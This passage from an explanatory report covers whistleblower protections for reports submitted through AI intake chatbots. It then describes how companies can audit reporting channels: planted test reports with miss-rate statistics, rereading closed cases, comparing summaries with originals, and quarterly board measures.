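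Before suing, an employee must complain to the Labor Department under AIR21's procedures, which include a 90-day deadline. The longer limits that Gitau and colleagues list apply to the lawsuit: six years from the retaliation or three from discovering it, with a maximum of ten. Unless Congress changes the wording, someone who waits four months to complain may have no claim.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered that bill the best chance of a vote. Wider Senate talks on AI safety then stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Bills that haven't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. The sponsors may then have to start again, under the Democratic majority that Dille (2026) describes in *Tech policy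 coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

A bipartisan draft of a federal law would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's employee protections survived.

### Does telling a chatbot count as a report?

Suppose the engineer had typed his warning into an AI intake chat, and the software had closed it as a duplicate before anyone read it. No court appears to have decided whether that is a protected report, or whether the company then knows about the latches. The wording of the laws gives some guidance:

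| Law | Recipient inside the company | Would an unread report count? |
|---|---|---|
| AIR21 | The "employer" | Probably, because the employer's own system took it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | A supervisor, or another "person working for the employer" who can investigate | Doubtful until a person receives it |
| SB 53 | A "person with authority" over the reporter, or a covered employee who can investigate | Doubtful until a person receives it |
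| Federal AI bill | A supervisor, or another "individual" whom the reporter reasonably believes can act | Doubtful, though the reporter's belief may help |
| EU directive | The organization, through its internal channel | Probably |
| UK law | The employer, including through a procedure that it has authorized | Probably |

An employer could argue that software is not a person. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system can't be an inventor, because "individual" in patent law means a human being.

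The employee could answer that the company chose to take reports through software and can't now deny receiving them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case concerned information a chatbot gave a customer, but the reasoning seems to apply to information given to a chatbot as well. The employee has the fairer argument, since he did exactly what the company asked, but relying on it would be unwise while it remains untested.

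SB 53 might not protect an employee from retaliation even if they use the official reporting channel correctly. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously "to the large frontier developer", and a chatbot could probably satisfy this requirement. But the ban on retaliation covers reports to listed people, so a report that only a chatbot receives might fall outside it. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that an internal process for reporting violations necessarily reaches someone with authority to discover them. That assumption is reasonable for a traditional hotline, but not if software can close a report before a person sees it.

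The Institute also points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use it without being protected.

What the company knows is a separate question, and it matters in two ways.

To win a retaliation case, an employee generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected that he had reported a concern. If an engineer reports a concern through intake software, nobody sees the message, and his manager fires him for lateness, the firing is not retaliation. But if the software sent the manager a notice quoting the message, the engineer could use the log of that notice to prove that the manager knew, even if the compliance office never opened the case.

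The hardest case is one in which a report harms the person who made it even though nobody knew about it. For example, the software might mark the engineer as "high conflict", and a second program might use that mark to choose whom to lay off. His report would have contributed to the dismissal, and *Murray* doesn't require retaliatory intent, but the company could argue that nobody knew about the report. A California law signed in September 2026, which Lau and colleagues describe, forbids employers to leave firing decisions to AI alone. This should at least give a court a person to question, though that person may have seen only the mark.

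What the company knew also matters if a latch later fails and hurts someone. Many safety rules hold a company responsible for dangers it could have discovered with reasonable care, which surely includes reading its own hotline reports. But a victim who must prove that the company actually knew of the danger would have a harder case. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats programs as tools of the people who use them, so software may have no knowledge of its own to pass on to the company. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades made by software, Singapore's highest court looked instead at what the programmer had known. Those programs followed fixed rules, so the case is an uncertain guide to language models.

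A company can remove much of the doubt about whether a submission counts as a report by adding one sentence to its policy: "Anything you submit here counts as a report to the chief compliance officer from the moment you send it." A company that refuses to add this sentence keeps the option of denying that it received a report.

### Records to keep

Employees can protect themselves by repeating the report to a person. A short email to a named compliance officer or supervisor is enough: "On March 2, I reported through the hotline that batch 12 failed its strength test. My report number is 73." The employee gives up anonymity, but an anonymous reporter may find it hard to prove that the employer knew who made the report.

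The engineer should keep, at home and on his own device:

- the text of each report, its number, and the date and time he sent it
- the name of everyone who received it, or a note that the recipient was software
- every acknowledgment and reply, and a note of any promised reply that never came
- a dated diary of relevant conversations, written the same day, with the names of witnesses
- his performance reviews and pay records from before and after the report
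- his employment contract, equity documents and any confidentiality agreement
- the dismissal letter and any reasons the company gave him

He should keep only copies he is entitled to have. Taking customer data, trade secrets, lawyers' advice or files he has no permission to open could give the company a lawful reason to fire or sue him. For the strength test, he can note the file's name, location and date so that a regulator or court can demand the file. He should also check state law before recording a conversation, because California generally requires everyone's consent to record confidential conversations, while New York requires only one participant's.

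He should have a lawyer review these records before he signs a severance agreement, and well before July 30, his deadline under AIR21. An internal investigation or appeal doesn't normally extend that deadline.

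## Testing whether reports get through

Legal protection for whistleblowers does little for the people around a dangerous machine if nobody receives the report about it. In *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested how hotlines work in practice. He tried the phone lines, websites and email addresses of 250 randomly sampled large and mid-sized companies listed in the United States.

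Soltes was able to test the lines at 231 companies, and 49 of them, about a fifth, had at least one obstacle to reporting. The most common was a link to a hotline vendor's general page instead of the company's own form. Two phone lines were dead, and messages to four email addresses bounced. One email hotline described as anonymous accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the hotline told Soltes he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to phone him back and offer to take his report, which was supposed to be anonymous.

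Soltes then sent four questions through the online channels. They concerned a favor for a city council member, a supervisor who wanted to hold back invoices, a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally, and an employee who feared that not drinking with clients would hurt their career. Each question went to about 160 companies, for a total of 638 messages. About 90% got an answer within two weeks, not counting automated replies, and the average wait was 4.7 days. The version published in a journal in 2020 may have slightly different figures.

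Fewer companies seem to ignore their hotlines than people suspect, at least among large companies. The broken links and dead numbers are easier to fix. Soltes suggests that many of these channels worked at first and later stopped working, so someone should try every number and link each month.

However, Soltes couldn't tell whether the companies that answered would also investigate. He asked about things that might happen, gave no further details when companies requested them, and couldn't see what anyone did afterwards. He quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost the company more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

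The answers also varied in quality. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the council member, about half approved the favor and half forbade it. Two companies referred the invoice question to human resources, although it concerned possible accounting fraud. Replies signed by a named person were much more likely than other replies to call the invoice problem serious (18% versus 4%). This is consistent with the case for a named recipient, but companies that sign their replies may differ in other ways. Software can now write a reply that looks personal, so getting one is weaker evidence that a person read the report than it was when Soltes ran his test in 2017.

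### What the number of reports can show

The number of reports would be a convenient test of a channel because companies already count them. Two accounting professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, compared companies' use of NAVEX's reporting system from 2004 to 2017 with their later legal troubles. Welch (2020) writes in *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that companies with more internal reports had 6.9% fewer pending material lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Regulators also fined them less.

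These effects are fairly small. In Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year, or about two fewer for a company with 50. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one that gets more reports than five in six others.

It is also unclear whether more reports lead to fewer lawsuits. Companies with more reports tend to be older and more profitable, and good managers could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch controlled for industry and year, which helps, but in Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch* (2019), Welch said he still hoped to use differences in countries' regulations to establish causality. The data also cover only NAVEX's customers.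 A high count isn't enough, since Wells Fargo had plenty of reports and still paid large penalties.

A low count is even harder to interpret, because it depends on trust as well as the number of problems. A factory with 10 problems and complete trust will produce 10 reports, and so will a factory with 100 problems where people report one in ten. Managers can also lower the count, and Welch observed that the easiest way is to hide the phone number. Soltes found that 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, and that companies with signs of weak financial controls did so more often.

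Small sites can also go a year without a report by chance. At the invented company's rate of 1.5 reports per 100 employees, a plant with 200 people would average three reports a year. If reports arrive independently, the chance of getting none is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a year without reports is a good reason to visit. At a site with 50 people the chance is 47%, so a year without reports is very weak evidence that something is wrong.

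When a channel receives few reports, an anonymous survey can help show whether employees are afraid to report problems or have few to report. It should ask whether they saw anything dangerous or dishonest in the past year, and whether they told anyone. If many saw something and few reported it, the low number of reports is a bad sign. But neither the survey nor the number of reports shows what happens to a report after it arrives.

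### Planted reports

A planted report can test the whole route from the web form to the recipient. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which prosecutors use to judge companies, asks whether a company tests its hotline, for example "by tracking a report from start to finish".

Government auditors used this method on a crisis line for veterans. For GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2016), investigators made 119 covert calls and estimated that staff answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds and 99% within two minutes. But 4 of their 14 test text messages got no response. The Department of Veterans Affairs had relied on its text-message provider to monitor the text service. The provider had reported no problems, but it told the investigators that it didn't routinely test the service. A company should therefore test each route separately, and not assume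 that a route works because the vendor hasn't reported a problem.

Suppose the invented company lets software decide which reports people read, and the software misses 20% of serious ones, as assumed earlier. If the company plants 20 serious reports, the chance that at least one goes missing is:

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 0.988, or about 99%

Even if all 20 planted reports get through, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true miss rate is no higher than about 14%. With a miss rate of *m*, the probability that all 20 get through is (1 − *m*)²⁰, which falls below 5% when *m* is above about 14%. At a 14% miss rate, a company that receives three real warnings a year would lose at least one in 36% of years. To lower the limit to 5%, the company needs 59 planted reports without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

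| Planted reports, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible | Yearly chance of losing at least one of three serious reports at that rate | Chance that the test would have exposed a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 59% | 89% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% | Over 99.9% |

The company can run most of the 300 planted reports through a separate copy of the intake software, since sending them all to real people would double those people's workload. It can repeat this whenever the vendor changes the model or the settings. The rest still have to go through the live channel, because the copy can't show whether the recipient was on holiday or never got the alert.

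The Justice Department also asks what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI. The company can measure this baseline by giving the same planted reports to a few trained people. If they miss 10% and the software misses 5%, people would miss more reports if they replaced the software, though having them read everything after the software could still help.

### Why planted reports must resemble real ones

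These calculations are valid only if planted reports get the same treatment as real ones. Compliance officers who reviewed Soltes' first drafts found them too precise and well formatted, so he rewrote them in a more casual style. He also sent them in random order over two months. A company should do the same, and send its planted reports from outside its own network so that nobody can recognize the source.

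The planted reports also have to be as difficult as real ones. In the earlier example, the intake software missed 5% of clear warnings and 65% of vague ones, for an overall rate of 20%. If the company planted 20 clear warnings, the software would have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of a perfect score, even though it misses one in five real warnings. With 15 clear reports and 5 vague ones, that chance drops to about 0.2%.

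Some of the planted reports should therefore begin with a quarrel and mention the danger late, as the technician's did. Others should come from someone who only heard about the problem from a colleague. Welch found that secondhand reports in NAVEX's data were 47.7% more likely to be substantiated than firsthand ones, though staff may be tempted to discount them. The stories need to differ, because software that misses one report will probably miss 19 near-copies of it.

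### The ethics of sending false reports

A planted report deceives the people who receive it and takes up their time. Lawyers at Soltes' university worried about fraudulent misrepresentation, so he agreed not to publish the companies' names and wrote his messages as questions about things that might happen, which were unlikely to prompt a costly investigation.

A company that tests its own channel can consent to the deception, but its employees haven't done so individually. A false accusation could also harm an innocent foreman. These rules would reduce the risks:

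- An independent director approves the test and keeps the list of planted reports.
- The company tells staff that it runs tests, but not when.
- No planted report accuses a real person, unless that person has agreed to it.
- The recipient writes down the danger and the planned response, then calls the director, who says whether the report is a test. If the director doesn't answer at once, the recipient acts as if it is real.
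- Nobody loses pay or a job over a missed test.

The fourth rule is important because people can learn from planted reports to ignore real ones. If a recipient gets 20 planted serious warnings and 3 real ones in a year, 87% of them will be fake. Even with six planted warnings a year, two thirds would be fake. Recipients would have good reason to guess that the next warning is a test, so they must never be allowed to act on that guess. The company could reasonably run 20 live tests when the channel opens and about six a year after that.

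### Rereading closed cases

Rereading reports finds real mistakes without deceiving anyone. Suppose the software has left 180 of the year's 300 reports unread, and one of them contains a serious warning. If an auditor rereads 30 of those 180 at random, the chance of finding the warning is 30 ÷ 180, or one in six.

Reading those 30 would take ten hours at 20 minutes each, and reading all 180 would take 60 hours, or $6,000 at $100 an hour. At this size, reading everything makes more sense than sampling. A sample, such as the director's quarterly one, is still useful for finding common faults.

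A second review can find reports that may need urgent attention. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Handling of Tips* (2024) reviewed 327 incidents involving alleged sexual abuse of children and flagged 42 of them, or 13%, for possible immediate attention. In one case the FBI had taken no appropriate action for over a year against a registered sex offender, who allegedly abused at least one more child in that time. Prosecutors indicted him after the auditors raised the case.

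The FBI had previously reviewed its own files from an earlier period and initially found that 192 of 4,265 records with similar allegations, or 4.5%, had deficiencies that warranted another look. The two reviews used different standards, so the gap doesn't prove that the FBI was too easy on itself. But the person who rereads a company's cases should not be the one who closed them, or work for that person.

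### Comparing summaries with originals

Two readers can test a summary better than one auditor who reads it next to the original, because the auditor may excuse omissions that the original fills in. One reader sees only the summary and the other only the original, and each writes down the main danger and how soon someone must act. The summary of the technician's message fails if its reader writes "staff conflict, no hurry" while the reader of the original writes "unguarded machine, today".

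Random sampling is inefficient here as well, because a sample of 30 of the 300 reports has only a 27% chance of including any of the three serious ones. The company should instead compare all of its roughly 23 safety reports a year, plus a few from other categories in case someone has mislabeled a hazard.

The same test works for summaries written by people. Soltes had planned to make reports by phone, but found that the report a company received depended heavily on the skill of the operator who took the call. If a company has recordings of the calls, it should compare them with the operators' notes.

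### Matching receipts against cases

A report can also get lost between two departments that each believe they did their job. An FBI employee in Indianapolis said he had transferred the allegations against Larry Nassar, the gymnastics doctor who abused many young athletes, to another field office. That office said it never received them, and the FBI had no record of a transfer. Eight months passed without any activity.

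The FBI then required staff to speak to the receiving office and confirm receipt of such transfers. When the Inspector General's auditors checked 26 transfers, they found documented conversations for 7 and full compliance for only 1. An organization that requires staff to confirm receipt therefore also needs to check that they do.

The invented company's monthly count of report numbers should also include a list of the cases the recipients sent to other departments and a list of the cases those departments confirm having. Any number missing from a list needs an explanation.

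Calls that end before the reporter gets a report number won't appear in the company's list of reports. While piloting his study, Soltes lost his connection to one hotline twice, after 11 and 13 minutes, both times while the operator was looking for a PIN to give him. The company can look for such calls by comparing the phone provider's count of calls longer than, say, three minutes with the number of phone reports. It should ask only for durations, because a list of callers' phone numbers would destroy their anonymity.

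### Asking past reporters

The technician knows better than any auditor whether the reply described her concern correctly and whether the interlock is back on. Three months after each case closes, the company can ask the reporter through the same message box:

- Did the person who replied understand what you were worried about?
- As far as you can see, is the problem still there?
- Has anyone treated you worse since you reported it?

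Reporters often can't judge the outcome of a case about a colleague, because companies rarely disclose discipline. Many reporters also won't answer. If 55% of the 300 reports are anonymous and people return to 31% of those, as at the median organization in NAVEX's data, the company can expect to reach only about 51 of its 165 anonymous reporters. Those who have given up on the channel are probably the least likely to return, so favorable answers from the rest deserve some skepticism. Even one credible account of retaliation deserves immediate attention, because retaliation can stop others from reporting.

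### Tracing incidents back to earlier warnings

Every test so far starts with a report that someone sent, so it misses warnings that never entered the system. To find those, a company has to start with harm that has already happened and check whether anyone had warned about it.

The US health department's inspector general checked whether hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems had caught known cases of patient harm. Investigators had identified the cases among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. They asked hospitals about 266 of these cases, and 154 hospitals responded. The systems had missed 49% of the cases, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). A similar review in 2012 had put the figure at 86%, TechTarget reports.

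Hospitals did not record half of patient harm events, often because staff had not thought of the event as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice (HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*). Counting incoming reports could not have revealed these missing events. Hospitals also investigated few of the events they did record.

After each serious injury, near miss or product failure, the invented company should search its old reports, including those closed as duplicates or off-topic. Someone from outside the plant should also ask the crew privately who knew about the danger and whom they told. If three people told the foreman and none used the hotline, the company has found a failure that planted reports would not reveal.

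Reviewers usually can't use this method until something has gone wrong, which makes near misses especially valuable. Hindsight can also make a vague remark look like a clear warning, so reviewers should judge an old report by what its reader could have known at the time.

### What the board should see

A board can follow the channel with eight measures each quarter. The thresholds below suit the invented company and are partly a matter of judgment:

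| Measure | Reading that should cause alarm |
|---|---|
| Planted reports that reached the named recipient in the original words and on time | Any miss, or no test since the software last changed |
| Longest time a report has waited for its first reader | More than two working days |
| Report numbers that no recipient has read or that disappeared in a transfer | Any without an explanation |
| Serious warnings found by rereading closed cases | Even one, which should lead to a rereading of every case closed in the same way |
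| Safety reports that looked less urgent in summary than in the original | Any that would have delayed action |
| Past reporters who say that the danger remains or that someone punished them | Any credible case, or hardly any replies at all |
| Serious incidents that someone had warned about | Any warning that never reached a person with authority |
| Reports per 100 employees at each site, next to the survey results | No reports from a site with 200 or more people, or a falling count while as many employees as before say they have seen problems |
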